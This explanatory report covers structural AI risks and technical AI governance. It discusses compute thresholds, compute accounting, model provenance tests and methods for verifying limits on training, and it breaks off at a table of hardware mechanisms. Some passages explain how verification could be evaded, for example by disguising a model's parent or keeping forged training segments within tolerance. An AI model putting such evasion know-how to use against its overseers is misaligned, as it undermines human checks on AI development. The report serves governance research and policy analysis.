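# Technical AI governance and whether AI labs can leave structural risks to policymakers

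## What are structural risks, and why might governing them need technical tools?

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are risks of harm that come from the incentives and interactions of many actors, so changing one person, company or AI system would not remove them. For example, two companies might each cut safety testing because they fear the other will. Technical AI governance covers the technical analysis and tools that help governments and others govern AI, such as methods for estimating how much computing power went into a model or for checking a company's claims about it.

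Technical AI governance is relevant to structural risks because labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, can do much more about their own systems than about one another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, puts structural risks out of scope, partly because these often call for new norms or institutions. Anyone building those institutions will need to know what the labs are doing, and much of that knowledge is technical.

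### The idea of structural risk

In the late 2010s, people who worked on AI policy mostly divided its risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant a person using AI for a bad end, such as deepfakes for political disruption. Accidents meant a system behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories draw attention to the last link in a causal chain (the person who misused the tool or the system that failed) and therefore to remedies for that link alone, such as ethics guidelines and punishment for the culpable. But harms often have earlier causes too. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped to widen the war.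 Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but any part they played fits neither category, because nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed.

Their test is to imagine that one agent had behaved differently, for example that the malicious user had lost interest or the careless engineer had taken more care. If the level of risk would stay about the same, the cause lies in the structure, meaning the environment and incentives that everyone in the situation faces. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

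AI and the structure around it influence each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing the structure is nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack only if it could still strike back afterwards, which is why it hides submarines and moves missiles around. If AI could sift sensor data well enough to find those weapons, the country's government would fear losing them in a first strike and be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis. A resulting war might involve no AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They see the same kind of effect in markets that tip towards big companies, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy.

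Structure can also shape what people do with AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

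Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, including Dafoe, define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. This differs slightly from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 test, as the Uber case shows. The crash would probably not have happened if somebody had left the brake on, so it is hard to count it as structural under the DeepMind definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about the level of risk, which would have changed much less because the next engineer would have faced the same market and the same chief executive.

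Such cases have led later writers to different views of structural risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps structural risk as a category and divides it into three, adding harmful feedback loops to the two directions of influence. This difference matters in practice because a lab can leave a category of risk to others, but if incentives also contribute to accidents and misuse, part of the problem stays with the lab.

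### Technical AI governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", where governance means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. To map the field, the researchers searched titles and abstracts in two scholarly databases for technical work on AI governance and found nothing. The paper, which has 33 authors, appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and in a journal in April 2025.

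"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" describes three uses for the field. Technical work can *identify* where governance needs to step in. For example, someone who tracks advances in video generation can warn of deepfakes before they spread. It can *inform* a choice between policies, such as registration and disclosure, when their effects depend on technical details. It can also *enhance* the options by providing a way to enforce or comply with a rule that otherwise couldn't be put into practice.

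In his talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) used watermarking to show how policy can get ahead of technology. A watermark is a hidden signal that marks text or images as AI-generated. Policymakers embraced the idea while it was still uncertain whether anyone could build a watermark that survives deliberate removal. Bucknall also cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard on which developers averaged 89% for reporting what their models can do, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for impacts. The low score for impacts may partly reflect ignorance rather than secrecy, since developers have few good ways to measure them.

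Reuel and colleagues arrange the field as a grid of six capacities, the things that governance must be able to do, and the four targets to which it applies them: data, compute (the hardware and processing that train and run AI models), models and algorithms, and deployment. Two of the capacities, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, cut across all four targets. They fill the grid with 101 example research questions.

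| Capacity | What it means | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | When a model shows no dangerous ability in a test, evaluators cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out |
| Access | Letting outsiders work with models, data and other resources | Auditors who can only send queries to a model may reach misleading results, but deeper access worries developers who fear theft |
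| Verification | Checking whether a specific claim is true | A developer who wants to prove which data it trained a model on may have to reveal the data, the model and the code to the checker |
| Security | Protecting AI components from theft, misuse and tampering | A tamper-proof casing for an AI chip must still let in heavy cooling and fast connections to other chips |
| Operationalisation | Turning goals and principles into workable rules | Regulators use training compute as a sign of risk, though a small model with targeted training can outperform a larger one |
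| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development and use change | Public databases of AI incidents draw on news reports, so they miss what companies keep to themselves |

Technical AI governance differs, at least in intention, from safety research, which tries to make an AI system itself less dangerous. Reuel and colleagues exclude safety research from the field except where it supports governance. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon is safety research, while giving customers proof that the model they are using is the one auditors examined is technical AI governance. They concede that the two overlap in security, where a tool that prevents model theft serves both purposes.

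They take no position on which policies are desirable or would work, and they point out that the aims behind their problems can conflict, as when broad access to a model makes it harder to secure. They also warn against techno-solutionism, which means relying on technical fixes for social problems that are often disputes about values. They call many of the tools they discuss "hypothetical and speculative", and some could do harm. For example, chips that reveal large private training runs could also let a government spy on people with legitimate uses for the same hardware. They write that solving every problem on the list would not solve AI governance. Some questions, such as which countries get a say in international decisions, depend mainly on politics.

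### From structural risks to technical tools

Together, the work of Zwetsloot and Dafoe and that of Reuel and colleagues support a five-step argument linking structural risks to technical AI governance, though neither group makes the whole argument.

1. **Reducing a structural risk takes a coordinated change in behaviour.** If changing one actor leaves the risk in place, several have to change together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assert this, and it follows almost directly from their test.
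2. **Coordination needs agreed limits.** Each party has to know what it is promising and what it can expect of the rest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count agreement on where to draw lines among the conditions for new norms and institutions.
3. **Limits need monitoring.** Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask for "technical means to monitor those lines", along with a shared definition of the problem and the political means to punish those who cross.
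4. **For AI, the means of monitoring concern chips, models, data and use.** These match the four targets in the grid. Reuel and colleagues do write that governments may need to verify whether other countries comply with international rules. Reading the grid as a list of tools against structural risk is an inference.
5. **Many of those means are immature.** Reuel and colleagues assert this throughout, and their policy brief describes the use of hardware mechanisms for governance as largely unproven.

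It would follow that progress on some structural risks has to wait, in part, for progress in technical AI governance.

Reuel and colleagues do not use the phrase "structural risk" or cite the 2019 article. They mention an AI race only when discussing an earlier research agenda by Dafoe, noting that a race that sacrifices safety could imply a need for technical security mechanisms. Their references to "systemic risk" come from the European Union's AI Act and another group's catalogue of risks. They come closest to the structural idea when they note that groups of interacting AI agents may develop capabilities or goals that nobody can trace to a single agent. In an appendix, they describe many of their problems as "technical prerequisites" for dealing with governance challenges raised by other writers, which is very close to the five-step argument. But they also list international dynamics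 there among the topics the grid leaves out.

Other papers explicitly describe how verification could help countries avoid a race. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts from the premise that the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to whoever develops it, while catastrophic risks spread across humanity. Each country may then have reason to race even if all would prefer to hold back, and verification lets them coordinate despite distrust. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also says that verification and enforcement make cooperation between rivals more likely.

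The argument fits some structural risks better than others. Its weakest step is the inference that coordination requires monitored limits. A law that makes companies pay for crashes changes engineers' incentives without anyone monitoring their chips. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle in domestic cases like Uber's is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. Job losses and monopolies seem to call for taxes and competition law more than for limits on AI development. Monitoring also doesn't have to rely on new technology, since an inspector can walk through a data centre. The five steps fit best where the parties distrust each other, can act unobserved, and have no common authority.

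### Rival developers

Suppose each of three labs would slow its most advanced work if the other two did, but none will do so alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes roughly this situation. It states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the field. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow its capability gains, and warned that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse.

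If one of the three labs slows down alone, the other two overtake it, and the most advanced models arrive at nearly the same time as they would have otherwise. The risk therefore passes the one-agent test, and the labs have to slow down together. Before they will bargain, they need a common view of the danger, which requires assessing it.

Then the labs need a specific limit, because "slow down" is too vague. Operationalisation turns it into something people can count. The labs might rule out training runs above a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations used to measure training compute, or they might restrict the use of AI to build its successors. Each version leaves gaps. For example, a lab could stay under a FLOP cap and still make rapid progress with better algorithms.

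Once a limit is in place, each lab will want to know that the others are keeping to it. Verification checks their claims. The checker needs access to records and perhaps to unreleased models, but must not pass one lab's secrets to another. Security stops a lab from tampering with the chips or logs that the checker relies on, and stops outsiders from stealing a model that the lab has agreed not to improve. The checker could examine any of the four targets, from the chips in a data centre to a model that a lab uses only internally. Ecosystem monitoring looks for a fourth developer who never signed. None of the six capacities provides a penalty for cheating, so penalties have to come from politics.

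Proposals for legislation already depend partly on technical tools. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the principles in Amodei's follow-up, which include testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside labs with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The evaluators are meant to address outsiders' lack of access to labs. The speed limit will need to be defined in much more detail, in terms that can be measured, before anyone can enforce it.

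How much such tools would help the three labs depends on what kind of game they are in. Labs that sincerely prefer to slow down together are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Mutual restraint is stable once it starts, but doubt about the others keeps it from starting, and verification directly addresses that doubt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the more common label, which is slightly wrong for such labs. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the others do. Proof that its rivals had slowed would only show a lab that it could now pull ahead, so penalties would be needed to restrain it.

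Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when profit-seeking firms can restrain themselves without a government. In their model two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pause) and 1 (race), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* somewhere in between. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the safety level, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Two firms that race together therefore gain capability faster than two that keep level with safety, by 1 − *g*, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Write λ for the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up the danger of racing from the point where both firms are level with safety. From there, pacing together pays both firms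 better than racing together when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

That shared interest does not guarantee restraint. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its own strategy. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much like in an assurance game, so two firms can keep racing even though both would be better off pacing. When the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not remove the racing equilibrium.

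The high-hazard result counts against the five-step argument, because in that case the firms hold back out of self-interest, with no agreed limit and no regulator. They can do so because each firm sees the other's exact capabilities. When Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide new capabilities until it deploys them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. So even firms that need no treaty need some information about each other's unreleased models. The model also assumes that the two firms agree on the size of the hazard, which cannot be said of real labs.

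## Can outsiders measure the compute behind a model and trace its origin?

Before rival labs can agree on a limit, or a government can impose one, someone has to choose what to measure. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, defends it as the best available proxy for what a model will be able to do. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check the estimate without seeing the model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect small companies. Most importantly, training compute tracks ability. The study reproduces a comparison of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI, in which models with more training compute were generally better at predicting the next word of a text.

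Compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks better than its performance on any one of them, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls as developers find more efficient methods. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time.

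### The thresholds in force

The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold is among the most capable and so poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

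These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) confirms that the chapter on general-purpose models applies. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

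California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Its law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates', according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The 10²⁶ figure comes from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

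Many people think the European threshold of 10²⁵ is now too low. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶, because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. France and Germany have also pushed for an increase. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. But because training is becoming more efficient, a regulator who wants to catch models at a fixed level of ability should lower the threshold over time. A regulator who can examine only a few models should raise it.

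### Counting from the chips

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. They always lose some of it, for example while they wait for data from one another. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

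10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is three times the European threshold and less than a third of the American one. At full utilisation, which no real run reaches, the same chips could do 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second way estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³), or again about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real estimates seldom agree this closely. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in 23 cases that Erben and colleagues examined. They want developers to report both results so that a large gap can prompt questions. The Commission accepts either method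 if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵.

An outsider rarely has all four numbers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. These providers already have billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware.

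If a provider knows only that a customer rented those 10,000 chips for 90 days, it can use the ceiling of 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations to rule out a 10²⁶ run on those chips in that time. It cannot prove that a 10²⁵ run took place. Such a run would need only 13% utilisation, but the customer may have left the chips idle, divided them among dozens of small experiments or used them to answer questions from the public. For 8-bit training, the ceiling rises to about 1.6 × 10²⁶, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers behind the 10¹⁵ figure, and the Commission counts all operations equally. The provider could then exclude a 10²⁶ run only by assuming that utilisation stayed below 64%. That assumption is fairly safe, since the Commission's own examples use 50%.

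Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to use the technical data they already have to tell a training run from everyday use and to estimate how much compute it consumed, rather than just a ceiling. Without access to the customer's code and data, they could not tell which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety evaluation. Some leading AI companies also own their data centres, making them both provider and customer. Heim and colleagues would place the same duties on those firms, but the regulator would then lose the independent source of information that makes the idea attractive. Erben and colleagues add that it is unclear whether Europe's AI Act gives regulators any right to cloud providers' data.

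### Deciding what to count

Even a lab with perfect records has to decide which computations belong to a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles. The main one is to count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system. Two others are exceptions, which let developers leave out the compute behind open models and data they obtained for free, and work done only to reduce risks to society. The other four would allow reasonable estimates, require an itemised report that auditors can check, set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and update the rules regularly.

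The cost threshold is separate because a model's cost doesn't always track the compute it uses. Paying people to write data is expensive but uses no compute, whereas generating data by machine uses a lot of compute for little money. New York's original bill also had a cost threshold, set at $100 million, but it applied only to models that met the compute threshold as well. Casper and colleagues want meeting either threshold to be enough.

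The European Commission also starts from a broad rule, counting all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes different exceptions. The table applies both approaches to a hypothetical model, with compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Item | Compute | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.0 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | Count | Count |
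| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1.7 | Count | Count |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | 0.1 | Count | Leave out, with a justification |
| Failed experiments whose results the lab discards | 3.0 | Leave out | Count |
| Training the lab's own larger "teacher" model | 40.0 | Leave out | Count |
| **Total** | **52.0** | **9.0** | **51.9** |

Under the Commission's rules, this model counts as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, it counts as 5.2 × 10²⁵, more than five times the threshold. Excluding the teacher model's compute would lower that figure to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is still over the threshold because it includes the failed experiments.

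The biggest item is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can become far more capable than its own training compute suggests. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the training of the stronger model it had partly learned from. They regard this as the most important loophole to close. They report that the Commission's draft guidelines counted the teacher's training compute, but the final version counts only the compute used to generate the teacher's private outputs. One reason for the narrower rule is that a lab may distil one large model into twenty small ones, some of them weak models that can run on a phone, and counting the teacher in full each time would put all twenty above the threshold. A full count measures how much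 a developer has invested, which is a better guide to the developer than to any one of its models. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models instead of single models.

Compute is hard to count in reinforcement learning because the model produces much of its own training material. It attempts a task many times, and the developer strengthens whatever worked. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. A rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count self-play, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data that another developer could reuse. The Commission counts that compute unless the data is publicly accessible.

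Counting safety work toward a model's compute total affects labs' incentives more than it affects the total. Casper and colleagues worry that a lab near a threshold might skimp on safety work to stay below it. But they also expect some developers to pass off capability work as safety work to exempt it, so they want a justification that auditors can examine. Safety work probably uses little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers, took only about 1% as much compute as the main training run of Meta's Llama 3 405B.

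Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a compute count that covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". That wording leaves unclear whether a teacher model's compute counts. The EU also has no formal technical standard for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the European Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one.

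None of these rules covers the compute used to run a model after training. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, which improves their results. The 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times as much. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the short one gets wrong, but the training count is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP either way. At a billion short answers a day, the model would use more compute in two months than its training did, which is one reason a cloud provider has to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

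### Tracing a model to its parent

A model's compute count also depends on whether it was built from another model. If a developer starts from an existing model's weights (the parameter values that training produced), the European Commission adds the compute that went into those weights. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, a company could use about 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the threshold, without taking on those duties. Regulators may therefore need to know whether one model descends from another, and a developer may have reasons not to tell them.

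Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a five-step test for whether one model was derived from another, which needs no access to weights or training data. The test relies on the similarity between a fine-tuned model's answers and its parent's, since fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little.

1. The tester draws random short prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
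2. The tester gives each prompt to the suspected parent and the suspected child, and records how often their first tokens agree.
3. The tester does the same with the child and a set of control models, which are similar in purpose to the parent but certainly not ancestors of the child. Their agreement shows how much unrelated models have in common.
4. For each control, a statistical test (a z-test for comparing proportions) gives the probability of seeing so large a lead for the suspected parent if it really agreed with the child no more often than the control does.
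5. Because many comparisons give chance many opportunities, the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten probabilities must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester declares a parent only if all ten pass.

Suppose the suspected parent agrees with the child on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control agrees on 520. The probability for that control is about 0.0002, so the result supports the suspicion. If the closest control agreed on 590, the probability would be about 0.3 and the test would be inconclusive. The correction limits only errors caused by chance in which prompts were sampled. Two medical models trained on similar data may agree unusually often even if neither descends from the other, and using more prompts would not solve that problem.

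Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion parameters from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs (recall). More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test picked up faint similarities unrelated to descent. When the tester already had a particular parent in mind, precision was close to 100%.

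Precision depends heavily on the controls. On the more varied of the two collections, it fell below 10% when the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls instead of all 57. Precision also depends on how common derived models are. They made up most of that collection (383 of 531), and a regulator who screened a population with few of them would make more false accusations for every correct one.

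These are good results for a test that uses only a model's answers, but they don't yet show that it would work for a regulator. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced models have. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the child's developer was not trying to defeat the test, and they acknowledge that deliberate disguise or very heavy retraining could hide a parent. A regulator could reasonably demand training records after a positive result, but a negative result proves little.

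Distillation also complicates provenance testing. Nikolić and colleagues define the problem as detecting lighter customisation such as fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures don't apply to distilled models. A distilled model learns from its teacher's answers but may start from a third company's weights, so the model it most resembles could be the one it started from. Provenance tests of this kind are therefore not a reliable way to find the teachers that the Commission's compute count leaves out.

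The tester also needs a list of possible parents and a way to query each of them. A model registry, an official record of models, their developers and the models they derive from, could supply the list. Public records are a weak substitute. Casper and colleagues describe provenance records for open models and data as often inconsistent, and partly for that reason leave such resources out of the count. The notifications that developers send to the European Commission could grow into a partial registry of large models, but it would miss many small derivatives and models that a lab uses only for research and development before release. A developer could also register a false parent, so a registry would be most useful alongside provenance tests that spot-check what developers declare.

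### Which structural risks the measurements bear on

Compute accounting is most useful for tracking how concentrated compute is. If cloud providers and labs kept comparable records, a government could add them up to see whether a handful of companies was gaining control of most of the capacity to train advanced models, which no single provider's records would show. Heim and colleagues mention that such records could reveal how compute is distributed within a country. The same figures would show how fast the largest training runs are growing, a rough measure of how hard the labs are racing.

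The number of developers who notify the Commission gives a first indication of how widely capable models have spread, but it misses capable models that stay below the threshold through distillation or more efficient training. Provenance tests help show which models depend on the same parent. If hundreds of companies build on one parent, they may all inherit the same flaw, and each company sees only its own product. Nikolić and colleagues intended such tests to help identify which other models came from a widely used model after an audit finds a fault in it.

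Neither a compute count nor a provenance test shows why a lab made its choices. Two labs could report identical runs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if one had cut its safety testing to release first. The "systemic risk" that the AI Act attaches to 10²⁵ FLOP is a property of a model, while a structural risk lies in the incentives around it. Erben and colleagues write that even the relationship between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood, partly because a dangerous ability becomes less dangerous as society builds defences against it. Effects on jobs, prices or public debate depend on who uses a model and for what, which neither measurement records.

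## Can anyone check that a limit on AI development is being kept?

Current AI rules depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to confirm a reported compute figure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. A regulator can at least demand records and fine a company that lies. Rival labs cannot do this to each other, and neither can rival governments, so each needs evidence that does not depend on the other's honesty.

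In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: checking what happens at declared sites, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, and found that most of the attention goes to declared sites.

### Checking declared sites

Suppose a lab has declared a data centre, and a verifier wants to know whether the lab trained only the models it reported. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this with a training transcript, a record of a training run detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of it.

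1. From time to time, firmware on the chips saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change at all. The verifier gets the hash, which commits the lab to those weights without revealing them.
2. The lab later produces a transcript of each run, with the snapshots, the code and the training data.
3. Inspectors collect the logs from a random sample of chips and match the hashes to the transcripts. A hash with no match suggests a run that the lab left out.
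4. The verifier picks segments of the transcript at random, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next, and compares the results.

The last step runs on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, so the lab does not have to give its model to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else, could in principle replace the cluster, but Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for training runs of this size.

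Random checks keep the cost down. If a share *f* of the segments is false, one check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*, and the chance that *k* independent checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. Suppose the lab in the earlier example, which ran 10,000 chips for 90 days, divided its run into 10,000 equal segments. Repeating 300 of them would take 3% of the original compute, or less than three days on the same chips. Smaller lies take more checks to catch. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, the verifier has a 26% chance of finding one with 300 checks and needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

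The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same segment rarely give identical weights, because chips working in parallel add numbers in slightly different orders and the rounding errors build up. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a forger can try to keep a false segment within that margin. If each check detected a false segment only half the time, the 95% would fall to 78%.

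Proof-of-learning, the earlier method that Shavit extended, has the same weakness. It also requires the prover to log snapshots and the order of the training data, and the verifier to replay parts of the run. Shavit left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future work, and Ansari still lists proof of training among the mechanisms that need research and development.

Proof-of-training-data is meant to show whether a particular dataset produced a particular model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed methods in 2023 that rely partly on a model's tendency to fit examples it has just seen a little better than new ones. A small amount of undeclared data may leave too faint a trace to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says the methods need further research before anyone can implement them. Even a perfect proof would only identify the data, so if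 an agreement limited the use of AI-written training text, inspectors would still have to work out which text an AI had written.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that keeps code and data private and can produce a signed report of which code ran. Nvidia's H100 has one, which relies on a secret key that the company fuses into each chip at the factory. A lab could use such a report to show that it ran a certain safety test and got a certain result, without giving anyone the model.

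Ansari, citing a 2025 paper, reports that this protection did not yet work across several chips at once, while the largest training runs use thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support this. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around Intel's older environment, SGX. A more basic problem is that companies designed these features for shared cloud computers, whose owner is usually not trying to break into the chips, whereas under an AI agreement the owner is the one suspected of cheating. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust keys that an American company had installed.

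Some newer designs therefore put less trust in the AI chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that record the data passing between machines. The lab commits to its records in advance, and the verifier examines a random sample of them on computers with no outside connection. The records could show which hardware processed what and when, which would help distinguish training from everyday use. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* combines special-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. These designs avoid some problems with trusted execution environments, but someone still has to build the equipment and persuade both sides that it is safe to install.

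Koopmanschap and Barten think declared sites are manageable even without these tools, because inspectors can always have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. On that view, better verification mainly lets a lab keep doing permitted work while an agreement is in force, which could matter a lot for whether anyone signs it.

### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that a registry could track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

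A registry also needs a way to confirm that a chip is still where its owner says. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way, means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

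That is an upper limit, and the chip is probably much closer, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. But if a server in Frankfurt gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, that does not show whether the chip is in Frankfurt, London or Warsaw. A reply within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 kilometres, and using several servers can narrow down its location further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check does not show what the chip is computing, and if a chip stops replying, an inspector has to find out whether somebody moved it or it broke.

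Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms. Some appear at more than one level of readiness because different versions are at different stages. The table lists the main examples.

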